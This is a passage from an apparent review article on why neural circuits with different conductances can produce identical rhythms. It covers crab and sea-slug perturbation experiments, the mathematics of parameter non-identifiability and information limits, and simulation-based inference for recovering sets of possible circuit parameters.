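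The pacemakers seemed to crash in two ways. In some, the voltage swings shrank gradually until they disappeared, while their frequency stayed steady. In others, full-sized swings stopped abruptly. One preparation, held at 35°C, switched back and forth between full oscillation and silence.

To find out how one kind of cell could fail in two ways, Rinberg and colleagues used a simple model with an inward current, an outward current and a leak. The model follows two quantities, the voltage *V* and a gate *n* on the outward current. If every conductance and gating rate has the same $Q_{10}$, warming multiplies the speed of both by the same factor *Q*:

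$$\frac{dV}{dt} = Q\,F(V,n), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = Q\,G(V,n)$$

Here *F* and *G* are the rates of change at the reference temperature of 11°C. The model goes through the same sequence of states *Q* times faster, so its duty cycle stays constant and it never crashes.

Real processes have different $Q_{10}$ values. With a $Q_{10}$ of 3 for the gate's rate, 1.5 for two of the conductances and 1.6 for the third, the model crashed at high temperatures. Two versions that both ran at about one cycle per second near 11°C could crash differently, one gradually and the other abruptly, depending on their conductances at 11°C.

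Rinberg and colleagues then created 15 versions by randomly varying each of the three conductances by up to 7.5 per cent. The versions behaved much alike near 11°C but diverged widely when heated. No conductance differed by more than about 16 per cent between any two versions, far less than the two- to sixfold differences measured in crabs. Seeing circuits crash in different ways is therefore good evidence that they differ, but not that the differences are large.

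Differences in the $Q_{10}$ values themselves could also contribute. A channel's $Q_{10}$ depends on its protein's structure, so it probably varies less between crabs than the number of channels does, but few experiments have tested this.

### When the currents change behind a steady rhythm

Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, extended this work to models of the whole three-cell circuit. They found 36 sets of conductances that produced a pyloric rhythm at 10°C. For each one, they then searched for sets of 24 $Q_{10}$ values that kept the burst order and phases steady up to 25°C, and they always found several. The temperature sensitivities can therefore be degenerate too, so even recording the rhythm at every temperature in this range might not reveal a circuit's settings.

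Warming changed the currents by different amounts. In one model's PD cell, one potassium current contributed most to ending the burst at 10°C and a different one did at 25°C, with a smooth transition in between. In another case, a current's peak fell by about half with warming, even though its conductance and gating rates had risen, because the cell's activity had changed when those channels opened.

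A circuit can therefore keep its phases while the mechanism behind them changes. As a result, experimenters who remove a current to find out what it does can get different results at different temperatures. When Alonso and Marder removed a potassium current from one model, the rhythm broke down at 10°C but stayed almost normal at 25°C. When they removed a different current from another model, it kept a slower rhythm at 10°C and fell silent at 25°C. For most types of current, about half of the 36 models responded differently to complete removal at the two temperatures.

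Some models' behavior also depended on their recent history. One stopped firing as it warmed and did not start again until it had cooled to about 2°C below the temperature where it had stopped. Within that gap, the model could be either active or silent with the same parameters. A difference between two circuits' responses is therefore evidence of different parameters only if both circuits started in the same state. History is less likely to explain the differences between real crabs. A crab's circuit can crash in much the same way each time, and in four preparations Tang and colleagues found no significant difference between warming and cooling between 7 and 23°C.

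### Modulators and acidity

The intact preparations that Tang and his co-workers heated still had their higher nerve centres attached, so neuromodulators continued to reach the ganglion. In *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators*, Haddad and Marder removed those inputs, which made the rhythm less stable when the temperature changed. They then added modulators one at a time. Proctolin and oxotremorine, a drug that mimics some of acetylcholine's effects, made the rhythm more resistant to heat, while serotonin made it less resistant. The preparations again differed considerably in how easily their rhythms crashed.

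A ganglion's crash temperature therefore depends partly on its chemical environment. Two ganglia that crash at different temperatures might have different channels, or they might just be receiving different modulators.

*Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* concludes that when a ganglion without modulatory inputs regains its rhythm, it also regains its tolerance to temperature. Recovery can change a circuit's conductances, so even a circuit that has regained both may have different conductances than before.

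In 2009, Grashow and colleagues tested whether a modulator can act reliably on circuits with different settings. They used the dynamic clamp to connect pairs of living gastric mill neurons and mapped which strengths of the artificial synapses and h-current made each pair burst in alternation. They then repeated the mapping in the presence of serotonin or oxotremorine.

Each substance enlarged the range of settings that produced alternating bursts. On average, it also made the bursts more frequent, but in some circuits it slowed them down. Grashow and colleagues suggested that hidden differences of this kind may explain why a drug that works in most patients has the opposite effect in a few.

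Changes in pH also affect the whole circuit. Alonso and Marder point to recordings in which crab ganglia differed in their responses to pH, much as they do in their responses to heat. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* (2024), experimenters heated crab ganglia in steps of 2°C at normal, acid and alkaline pH. The rhythm crashed at lower temperatures when the pH was extreme.

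### Neurons in a potassium bath

Potassium builds up outside neurons during intense activity such as an epileptic seizure. This reduces the difference in potassium concentration across the membrane, which changes the voltage at which potassium currents reverse. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026) simulated how neurons with different conductances respond to this buildup. They used a single-compartment model with sodium, potassium and chloride conductances. They ran the model with each of 500 sets of conductances at 20 potassium levels, from 7.5 to 17.5 millimolar, and sorted the resulting 10,000 voltage traces by how firing started and stopped.

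A separate comparison used three parameter sets, A, B and C. At 4.5 mM, A and B responded similarly to a brief injected current, while C responded differently. At 12.5 mM, all three burst without injected current, but B and C had the same type of burst and A had a different one. An investigator who tested the neurons at only one of these concentrations would therefore have grouped B with A or with C, depending on which concentration they used.

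This example shows that perturbations can reveal hidden differences but can't rule them out. Two neurons that start in the same state and respond differently to the same change must differ in some way. If they respond alike, another change might still separate them. Each further test that two circuits both pass makes a large hidden difference less likely, provided such a difference would affect the test's result.

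As potassium rose, some neurons in the larger set of simulations went through the same sequence of firing patterns but switched patterns at different potassium levels. To compare them, Cafaro and colleagues defined a neuron's resilience as the lowest potassium level that triggers a given pattern. The chloride conductance affected resilience more than the potassium conductance, which they had expected to have the largest effect. Raising either one made the neuron more resilient, while raising the sodium conductance made it slightly less so.

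This ranking may not apply to real neurons. The model held chloride concentrations constant while potassium concentrations changed, which weakened the effect of the potassium conductance near the transitions. The main finding depends less on the model's details, because it requires only that some neurons match at one potassium level and differ at another.

### A cut nerve in sea slugs

In the crab experiments, heat revealed that circuits differed, but it rarely showed which difference was responsible. Research on the sea slug *Tritonia diomedea* revealed more about the cause. Its central pattern generator for swimming has three kinds of neuron, whose axons cross between the two sides of the brain through a nerve called the pedal commissure. According to the review *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*,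 cutting this nerve stops about half of the animals from swimming and about half of isolated brains from producing the swimming rhythm.

Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, traced differences in how badly cutting a nerve impaired the swimming rhythm to an inhibitory synapse from a neuron called C2 onto another called VSI. The strength of this synapse determines where along VSI its spikes begin, and that starting point correlated with the severity of the impairment. While the nerve was intact, differences in the synapse had no noticeable effect on swimming.

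Some other property that varied along with the synapse could have produced the correlation, so Sakurai and colleagues used the dynamic clamp to strengthen or weaken the synapse artificially. This changed how severely the lesion impaired the rhythm but did not affect the rhythm of the intact circuit. Of the studies in this group, theirs gives the clearest evidence that one identified difference can have no visible effect under normal conditions but a large effect after an injury.

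The animals also differed in how well they recovered. *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* reports that the injured circuit recruits additional neurons, and that the extent of recruitment predicts how well the animal regains the ability to swim. The C2-to-VSI synapse accounted for the initial damage, but recovery depended on indirect pathways outside the usual swimming circuit, so the injury exposed a second hidden difference as the animals recovered.

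### Testing whole populations of models

Experimenters can apply only a few disturbances to each animal, but modellers can apply many to thousands of circuits. For *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) generated 750 model neurons based on cells in the crab's ganglion, each with randomly chosen conductances. They tested whether each possible pair could form a circuit in which the two neurons inhibit each other and burst in turn. With suitable synapses, about half of the 281,625 pairs could. The modellers studied 7,690 of these working circuits in detail.

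In all of these circuits, the second cell's burst began close to half a cycle after the first cell's. The circuits' periods ranged from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the circuits matched mainly in the relative timing of the two cells.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva raised or lowered one conductance in 15 steps and measured how far the timing shifted at each step. They summarised the result as a stability value,

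$$\theta = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} p_i$$

where $p_i$ measures how close the phase difference at step *i* is to its original value. A circuit that keeps its timing throughout has a high θ. One that fails after a few steps has a low θ, even if it tolerated the first steps well. A test with one small change would have missed this.

Certain groups of conductances had similar effects on stability in many different circuits. Some combinations of conductances also predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular disturbance, even when the others were unknown. A circuit's response to a disturbance therefore provides information about its conductances that its normal activity does not.

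Many neuromodulators and injuries alter several conductances at once, so the modellers also changed two together. They found that the stability under both changes could be estimated from the two separate values:

$$\theta_{1,2} \approx (\alpha\theta_1 + \beta\theta_2)^{\gamma}$$

The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the simulations. If this held in living circuits, experimenters could predict the effects of some combined disturbances without testing every pair. So far, the result applies only to one family of two-cell models.

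In each of their 100 pyloric models, Fournier and colleagues multiplied either all 27 intrinsic conductances or all seven synaptic conductances by random factors, which at the widest setting ranged from 0 to 2. They repeated this many times and used an automatic classifier to count how often the rhythm was still pyloric. In every model, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses more often than changes to the cells' own conductances.

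The comparison is somewhat uneven, because one test changes 27 parameters at once and the other only seven. This is less of a problem in further simulations of two of the models, in which Fournier and colleagues varied only two conductances at a time. The share of combinations that gave a pyloric rhythm was between 49 and 61 per cent for pairs of intrinsic conductances and between 62 and 94 per cent for pairs of synapses. Changes to synapses again disrupted the rhythm less often, but these simulations covered only a few pairs.

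One reviewer of Fournier and colleagues' paper noted that large changes to intrinsic conductances often stop a cell from bursting at all, which disrupts every cell it connects to. The model's synapses are also all inhibitory, so strengthening them has less and less effect. Another reviewer asked whether the result would hold in larger networks, which have more possible synapses per neuron. Fournier and colleagues restricted the claim in their title to rhythmic circuits in response.

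The models also differed in how much change they could tolerate. For the same pair of synapses, 62 per cent of the tested combinations gave a pyloric rhythm in one model and 88 per cent did in another. The two models had similar rhythms before the changes, so no one could have told from their normal activity which was closer to failure.

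## Why outputs alone cannot fix the mechanism

The normal rhythms of Fournier and colleagues' two models did not show which was closer to failure, because different sets of conductances can produce the same rhythm. A little mathematics makes this ambiguity precise and helps identify the measurements that would resolve it.

### From parameters to outputs

A circuit model is a map, a rule that assigns an output to every parameter set:

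$$y = f(\theta)$$

Here θ is the parameter set, such as a list of 34 conductances, *y* is the output, such as a list of burst timings, and *f* stands for everything the circuit does to get from one to the other. If *y*\* is the observed output and ε is the tolerance within which two outputs count as the same, the solution set is

$$\{\theta : |f(\theta)-y^{*}| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Someone who has only the output cannot narrow down the parameters any further than this.

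A toy model has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*, and its output is *a* × *b*. If an observer sees the output 12, the parameters could be (2, 6), (6, 2), (3, 4) or (1.5, 8). Even if the output must match exactly, every point on the curve *b* = 12/*a* is a solution.

Each independent number in the output usually removes one dimension from the solution set. Here, two parameters and one output number leave a curve of solutions. With 34 conductances and eleven independent numbers, as in Fournier and colleagues' models, about 23 dimensions would normally remain. A number that can be calculated from the others removes no further dimensions, just as learning that twice the output is 24 adds nothing if we already know the output is 12. In the search through twenty million circuits, nine of the fifteen features followed from the other six by arithmetic, so a precise match on all fifteen would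 fix only six independent numbers.

### Exact and practical non-identifiability

Repeating the measurement a million times with perfect instruments would still give 12, and every point on the curve would still fit. This is exact non-identifiability, which modellers usually call structural. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) defines structural identifiability as the ability to determine unique parameter values from ideal data, free of noise and arbitrarily precise. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) cautions that such a failure comes from the model and the choice of measurements, not from the software.

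Real neurons have the same problem. In the membrane equation, a channel's current depends on its maximal conductance multiplied by the fraction of its gates that are open. A conductance of 10 with 30 per cent of the gates open gives the same current as a conductance of 6 with 50 per cent open. Physiologists often study channels with a voltage clamp, which holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and measures the current. According to *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026), a single voltage step may not separate the two factors. *Parameter identifiability and identifiable combinations in generalized Hodgkin-Huxley models* (2015) concludes that, for a broad class of neuron models, voltage-clamp data determine certain combinations of parameters but not every individual parameter. Richer recordings can identify more parameters, provided the modeller's assumptions about the gates' starting state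 are correct.

In the toy example, a perturbation solves the problem. If an experimenter adds 1 to *a*, the setting (2, 6) gives 3 × 6 = 18, while (6, 2) gives 7 × 2 = 14. The new output is always

$$(a+1)\,b = ab + b$$

so the increase equals *b*. An increase from 12 to 18 means that *b* is 6, and *a* must then be 2.

This works only because the experimenter knows how much *a* changed. If *a* rose by an unknown amount *d*, the output would rise by *d* × *b*, another product of two unknowns. The setting (2, 6) with *d* = 1 and the setting (6, 2) with *d* = 3 both go from 12 to 18. Heating a ganglion is similar because it changes many conductances at once, by amounts nobody has measured in that animal. This is one reason the crashes showed that crabs' circuits differ but not how they differ.

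Even a well-chosen perturbation may fail to distinguish two settings in practice. Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to 2. A reading of 16 after the perturbation fits both predictions, 18 and 14, so it does not separate the two settings, although a reading without error would. This is called practical non-identifiability, and it depends on the data set as well as the model. More data can solve the problem. If the errors are random and independent, the average of 100 readings has about a tenth of the error of one.

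A common way to diagnose both problems is to fix one parameter at a series of values, refit the others each time, and see how much the fit worsens. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) explains that a flat profile indicates exact non-identifiability, because the parameter can change without any loss of fit. The table applies this method to *a*, using the sum of squared errors to measure the fit.

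| Fixed value of *a* | Best error, normal output only | Best error, normal and perturbed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 0 | 6.78 |

With the normal output alone, the profile is flat because for each value of *a*, some value of *b* gives exactly 12. With both outputs, only *a* = 2 fits perfectly. At *a* = 3, the best choice is *b* = 4.32, which gives 12.96 and 17.28 instead of 12 and 18. Whether this total squared error of 1.44 is large enough to rule out *a* = 3 depends on the noise.

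### When the average of the solutions fails

The average of (2, 6) and (6, 2) is (4, 4), which gives an output of 16 instead of 12. The average of any two different points on the curve *b* = 12/*a* gives an output greater than 12, because the curve bends towards the axes and the average lies above it.

Golowasch and colleagues found the same thing with their single-spike neurons. A cell with their average conductances fired extra spikes because it fell outside the L-shaped region. The usual statistics did not reveal this problem, since a histogram of either conductance alone did not split the cells into separate groups.

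They stated that averaging fails whenever the mean lies outside the region that the data occupy. They also suggested that when modellers adjust an averaged model by hand until it behaves properly, some of their adjustments may correct for the averaging rather than for errors in the measurements.

A different kind of average can sometimes help. Multiplying 2 by 6 and taking the square root gives about 3.46, and the setting (3.46, 3.46) produces 12. But choosing this average requires knowing the shape of the solution set, and most circuits have no such simple formula. A solution set can also contain several separate peaks of good fit, and repeated fits to the same data may then end at different parameter sets. *Dynamic causal modelling in probabilistic programming languages* describes this problem in a model of brain responses.

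### Stiff and free directions

Some changes to the parameters affect the output much more than others. In the toy example, the squared error is

$$E = (ab-12)^2$$

Its curvature in a given direction shows how quickly the error grows when the parameters move that way. A table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, contains all the curvatures at one point. At (2, 6) it is

$$H = 2\begin{bmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 72 & 24 \\ 24 & 8 \end{bmatrix}$$

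Its eigenvalues, 80 and 0, are the curvatures along its two eigenvectors. Moving along the stiff direction, where the curvature is 80, increases *a* by 3 for every increase of 1 in *b*, and both changes raise the output. Moving along the free direction, where the curvature is 0, increases *a* by 1 for every decrease of 3 in *b*, and the two effects cancel.

A small step in the stiff direction, to (2.3, 6.1), changes the output to 14.03, while a step of equal length in the free direction, to (2.1, 5.7), changes it only to 11.97. The second step still leaves a small error because it is straight and the solution curve bends. A larger step in the free direction, to (3, 3), gives 9, so curvature describes only the region near a solution.

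The directions also change along the curve. At (6, 2), the output is more sensitive to *b* than to *a*, but at (2, 6) it is more sensitive to *a*, so a single solution does not justify calling either parameter the important one.

The perturbation that adds 1 to *a* introduces a second error term, which changes the curvatures at (2, 6) from 80 and 0 to about 169 and 0.85. The error now rises in every direction, but one curvature is still about 200 times larger than the other, so noisy data would determine one combination of *a* and *b* far better than the other.

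*A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability has no generally accepted definition. It proposes to call all the parameters practically identifiable when the Fisher information matrix has an inverse. If every reading has the same amount of random noise, this matrix is proportional to the Hessian at a perfect fit, so it has an inverse as long as no curvature is zero. The perturbed toy example would therefore count as practically identifiable however noisy the readings were. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* instead uses the width of the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is closer to what an experimenter needs to know because it grows with the noise.

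In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) calculated the curvatures of performance for a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit. The model's twenty parameters set the number of channels of each type in each cell. They measured performance by how close the rhythm came to a target period or duty cycle. The largest curvature was about 10<sup>10</sup> times the smallest, and the curvatures were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between important and unimportant directions. The results were much the same for period and duty cycles.

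Error grows with the square of the distance moved, so the distance that produces a given error is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. A 10<sup>10</sup>-fold difference in curvature therefore means a 100,000-fold difference in distance. If a 10 per cent change in the model's softest combination of channels had a certain effect on performance, a 0.0001 per cent change in its stiffest would have the same effect, assuming that the local curvatures still applied over the larger change.

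These soft directions usually mix many channel types. A circuit that is insensitive to changes along one of them may still fail if it loses one channel entirely. In the toy example, *a* can vary widely, but if it is zero, no value of *b* gives 12.

Bauer and colleagues also examined a simple recurrent network of 100 neurons with 10,000 connection strengths. Only about 100 curvatures were clearly above zero, because changes to the output weights can compensate for changes in all the other directions. These other directions are exactly free, so better measurements of the output would not help identify them. The 100 or so curvatures above zero covered about five orders of magnitude, so some of their directions are soft and would be identifiable only with very precise data.

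Bauer and colleagues argue that variation between animals is therefore not evidence that natural selection failed to bring circuits close to the best possible performance. If parameters vary as much as a given average performance allows, they will vary most in the soft directions, where changes affect performance least. This prediction assumes that nothing else restricts the parameters. In crabs, calcium-based regulation and the need to keep working as the temperature changes probably both restrict them. A score based on period or duty cycle at one temperature does not measure whether a circuit works at other temperatures.

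### What the outputs do determine

All the solutions in a large set can still share features. An output of 12 does not determine *a* or *b* individually, but it determines their product and shows that neither is zero.

Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, looked for such shared features in networks whose neurons respond in proportion to their total input but stay silent when that total is negative. In their simplest case, one neuron receives two inputs through synapses of strength $w_1$ and $w_2$. When both inputs are 1, the neuron's response is 1, so

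$$w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

When the first input is 1 and the second is −1, the neuron is silent. Its total input could then be zero or any negative number, so

$$w_1 - w_2 \le 0$$

Strengths of (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−2, 3) all satisfy both conditions. The first synapse can therefore excite, be absent or inhibit. The second must exist and excite, because its strength is at least 0.5 in every solution. An anatomist could test this prediction by looking for the synapse.

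Silence is weaker evidence than a response because it sets only an upper limit on the total input. If a neuron has more inputs than measured responses, its synaptic weights can also vary in some directions by any amount without changing those responses. Outside knowledge can remove some of this ambiguity. If biological constraints kept the combined strength $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$ below 1, the first synapse would also have to be present and excitatory.

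Biswas and Fitzgerald assume that the experimenter has recorded every relevant neuron and that neuromodulators have no effect. Their method also applies only to steady responses, so a researcher could not use it alone to interpret a pyloric rhythm.

### Counting the evidence in bits

The amount that an output reveals can also be expressed in bits. One bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. If an observation reduces the number of possibilities from $N_0$ to $N_1$, it supplies

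$$\log_2\frac{N_0}{N_1}\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 1 to 12. There are 144 possible pairs, so identifying one takes about 7.2 bits. Six pairs have a product of 12, so observing that output supplies about 4.6 bits and leaves 2.6 missing. Adding 1 to *a* gives a different product for each of the six pairs, so observing the new product supplies the missing bits.

The counts that Prinz and colleagues published in 2004 allow the same calculation for their model pyloric circuits.

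| What the observer knows | Circuits left | Bits supplied | Bits missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rhythm | 20,250,000 | 0 | 24.3 |
| All three cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 2.3 | 21.9 |
| All fifteen features are in the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 5.5 | 18.8 |
| All fifteen features are within 10 per cent of one medium-speed circuit's | 633 | 15.0 | 9.3 |

Knowing that a circuit produces a lobster-like rhythm therefore provides less than a quarter of the information needed to identify it. Knowing that it matches the rhythm much more closely provides over 60 per cent, so precise measurement helps a great deal. But that still leaves 633 candidates. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit on average, so identifying the circuit would take about ten more tests, even if each one split the remaining candidates roughly in half.

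These figures give equal weight to every point on an arbitrary grid. If the modellers had tested twice as many strengths for each of the seven synapses, within the same limits, the total would have risen by 7 bits. If the same share of circuits had passed, all 7 extra bits would have been missing, and the bits supplied would not have changed. Wider limits would have changed the bits supplied. With continuous parameters, no finite number of bits would specify a circuit exactly.

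The starting figure of 24.3 bits also leaves out the choice of cells for the small pools. Each cell came from a database of about 1.7 million neurons, so specifying three freely chosen cells and the synapses would take about 79 bits. Living crabs are also not equally likely to have every circuit on the grid, because their regulation favours some combinations of conductances over others. The table therefore measures how much the rhythm reveals about the circuit within this search, not how much a living crab's rhythm reveals about its circuit.

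### Machines that no outside test can tell apart

So far, the experimenter has had one or two outputs to work with. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that even someone who could try every possible input would not necessarily learn how a system works.

Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines the output. The experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot open the machine. For example, a lamp with one button might have two states, off and on, and switch between them with each press. Another lamp might have four states in a ring, with the outputs off, on, off and on, and move to the next state with each press. If both start at off, their mechanisms are exactly non-identifiable, because no sequence of presses,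 however long, will show which lamp has four states.

Moore also proved that after any finite experiment, some other machines would have given the same results, even though a longer experiment could distinguish them from the real one. Someone who has pressed the button 100 times cannot rule out that the lamp counts the presses and sticks at the 101st.

A known limit on the number of states changes this. If two machines have at most *n* states each and behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. The lamp that sticks at the 101st press needs about a hundred states to keep count, so an experimenter who knew that the lamp being tested had at most ten could rule out this mechanism. The experimenter would have to learn the limit from something other than the experiment. Knowing it would still not distinguish the two-state lamp from the four-state one,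 because they behave identically.

A related construction applies to neural networks. A network is recurrent if signals can return to where they started, as in the pyloric circuit, where the pacemaker and LP inhibit each other. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in one direction only. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every recurrent network of a certain kind has a feed-forward counterpart with the same behavior. The networks in the proof consist of on-off units that all update together in discrete steps, each with some randomness.

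The twin of a network of *n* units over *T* steps contains a separate copy of all the units for every moment from 0 to *T*, making *n*(*T* + 1) units in total. The first copy holds the starting state. Each unit in a later copy follows the same rule as the original unit but takes its input from the copy before it. After *T* steps, the last copy has exactly the same probabilities as the original network, although no signal has gone round a loop.

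The twin can be far larger than the original network. If a three-unit network updated every millisecond, its twin for one minute of activity would need 180,003 units. The twin also matches only at the chosen horizon, whereas a recurrent circuit can keep running. The proof therefore shows that a fixed test of inputs and outputs cannot establish that a network has loops. A biologist who knew that an animal had only thirty neurons could still rule out the twin, much as a limit on states rules out the counting lamp.

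He and his colleagues also describe two networks of equal size. One is recurrent: each of its four units receives input from the other three and should switch on when an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The other network is a chain of four units, in which the first is random and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7 per cent of the time. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later.

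A unit's fidelity is twice its reliability minus 1, so a unit that guesses has a fidelity of 0 and a perfect one has a fidelity of 1. The effect of the input on the output is the product of the fidelities along the way:

$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.155 \approx 0.394 \times 0.394$$

The four factors on the left belong to the recurrent network and the two on the right to the chain. In both, the output matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time, whatever the initial states of the other units. As in the toy example, the observer sees only the product. The two networks behave the same at a delay of two steps but differently after one step or three, so a more varied test of behaviour would distinguish this particular pair without looking inside them.

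### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues use such examples to introduce a general theory of what experiments can establish. They consider claims of the form

$$F(\theta) > c$$

where θ is now the full mechanism, *F* is some numerical property of it and *c* is a threshold. In the toy example, the claim might be that *b* is greater than 4. A mechanism falsifies the claim if it makes the claim untrue, as (3, 4) and (6, 2) do here.

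A certificate is a rule for deciding when to stop the experiment and declare the claim true. Its error level, α, is the highest probability with which it may declare a false claim true, whichever mechanism is the real one. The theory reduces the difficulty of the task to one number, the information distance:

$$D^{*}(\theta) = \max_{q}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_k q_k\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^k_{\theta}\,\|\,P^k_{\theta'}\right)$$

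Each *k* is something the experimenter can do in a trial, such as measuring the output normally or after a perturbation, and $q_k$ is the share of trials devoted to it. $P^k_{\theta}$ gives the probabilities of the possible results under the real mechanism θ, and $P^k_{\theta'}$ gives them under a falsifying mechanism θ′. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial provides for θ against θ′. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The "inf" selects the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, and the "max" selects the best division of trials against it.

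If $D^{*}$ is zero, some falsifying mechanism produces the same data or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. No certificate can then declare the true claim with a probability greater than α, however many trials the experimenter runs. If $D^{*}$ is above zero, certification is possible, but a certificate that is sure to succeed needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^{*}}$$

trials. The logarithm is the natural one, so the unit of evidence is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For an error level of 5 per cent, log(1/α) is about 3.

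Suppose the true setting is (2, 6) and each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 4. If the experimenter measures only the normal output, (3, 4) also gives 12, so $D^{*}$ is zero and the data cannot support the claim that *b* is greater than 4. If the experimenter can also add 1 to *a*, the alternative hardest to rule out is (3.25, 4), which gives 13 and 17, while the true setting gives 12 and 18. The best plan divides the trials equally between the two measurements. $D^{*}$ is then 1/32, and certification takes at least 96 trials. If the standard deviation were ten times as large, it would take about 9,600. The theory covers both exact non-identifiability, where $D^{*}$ is zero, and practical non-identifiability, where $D^{*}$ is small.

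Knowledge from outside the experiment can reduce the number of trials needed. If the experimenter already knew that (6, 2) was the only possible alternative, they could use every trial for the perturbed measurement, where the outputs are 18 and 14. $D^{*}$ would rise to 0.5 and the minimum would fall to 6 trials.

The formula gives a lower limit, which certificates approach only as the error level α shrinks towards zero. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, their adaptive method needed 4.65 times this limit on average when α was about 5 per cent. It came within 7 per cent of the limit only when α was far smaller than any experimenter would need.

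### What changes when one unit is recorded or set

For the recurrent network and the chain, $D^{*}$ is zero as long as the experimenter only sets the input and reads the output two steps later. Recording a single unit inside the network distinguishes them. He and colleagues calculate that about 17 such trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network, even if the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Recording all four units reduces the number of trials needed to about four.

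Those odds apply to a choice between two known networks. Establishing a general claim is usually much harder, because the data must rule out every mechanism that would make it false. He and colleagues tested claims about integrated information, which measures how much a network's units constrain one another as a whole. One theory identifies it with consciousness. Their best method needed a median of about 39,000 observed updates, with all four units recorded, to certify that a four-unit network had more than 1.004 bits of integrated information.

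Internal recordings can also miss part of the mechanism. If the experimenter leaves one of the four units unrecorded and watches only one update at a time, the data contain no information about how reliable that unit is. Networks whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits then produce identical data. For comparison, the largest value any four-unit system can have is 1.21 bits. Recording for a second step can supply some of the missing information.

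With two hidden units in a five-unit network, longer recordings cannot determine the two hidden fidelities, because the data depend only on their product. Fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 produce the same data as 0.8 and 0.4, or any other pair that multiplies to 0.32. Setting one of the hidden units to a chosen state once is enough to distinguish such pairs. This has the same role as adding 1 to *a*.

A property can also be hard to certify when it seems to hold by a wide margin. Integrated information can jump when a network's parameters change slightly. In one family of networks, it stayed at least 0.389 bits above the claimed threshold right up to such a jump, but $D^{*}$ shrank with the square of the distance to the jump. Halving the distance therefore quadrupled the effort needed to certify the claim. The difficulty depends on how closely the nearest falsifying mechanism can imitate the real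 one, and the size of the margin is a poor guide to that.

For the same reason, a model that predicts almost perfectly may still be wrong about the mechanism. He and colleagues fitted artificial networks to about 262,000 observed updates from networks of the same type. The fitted networks' predictions differed from the originals' by less than 0.00004 nats per update on average, yet about 1 per cent of the fitted networks gave a value for integrated information that was wrong by more than 20 per cent.

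All these guarantees hold only if the real system belongs to the family of mechanisms the experimenter considers. Otherwise, the certificate may be wrong at a rate above α. He and colleagues compared several ways of recording a network and found that the method that gave the most precise answers when the model was correct was the worst at revealing an incorrect model.

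## How modellers recover sets of possible circuits from recordings

When many parameter sets fit a recording, reporting only the best one hides how uncertain the mechanism is, so modellers can instead report every set that fits. Prinz, Bucher and Marder searched for these sets on a grid of parameter values, but a grid quickly becomes too large as parameters are added. Testing just five values for each of the 31 conductances in a pyloric model would take about 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> simulations.

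Simulation-based inference trains a neural network on simulated recordings to infer which parameters could have produced a circuit's activity. This avoids searching a grid of parameter values. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) adapted the approach to neuroscience in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*.

### Working backwards from a recording

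The method rests on Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\,|\,x) \propto p(x\,|\,\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Here θ is a parameter set and *x* is the recording, or a summary of it. The prior, *p*(θ), expresses how plausible each parameter set was before the recording. The likelihood, *p*(*x*|θ), is the probability that θ would produce *x*. Together they give the posterior, *p*(θ|*x*), which is high for parameter sets that fit both the recording and the prior.

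For most detailed neuron models, nobody can calculate the likelihood, because that would mean adding up every way in which random noise could lead from the parameters to the recording. Running the model is much easier, so the method relies only on simulations:

1. Choose a plausible range for each parameter and draw a parameter set at random.
2. Simulate the circuit with those parameters.
3. Summarise the output in a few numbers, such as the cycle period and burst durations.
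4. Repeat many times, then train a neural network to take a summary and return a probability distribution over parameter sets.
5. Give the trained network the summary of a real recording.

Training adjusts the network to make this total as small as possible:

$$-\sum_j \log q(\theta_j\,|\,x_j)$$

Each *j* is one simulation, and *q* is the probability that the network assigns to the parameters used in that simulation. The network performs poorly if this probability is low.

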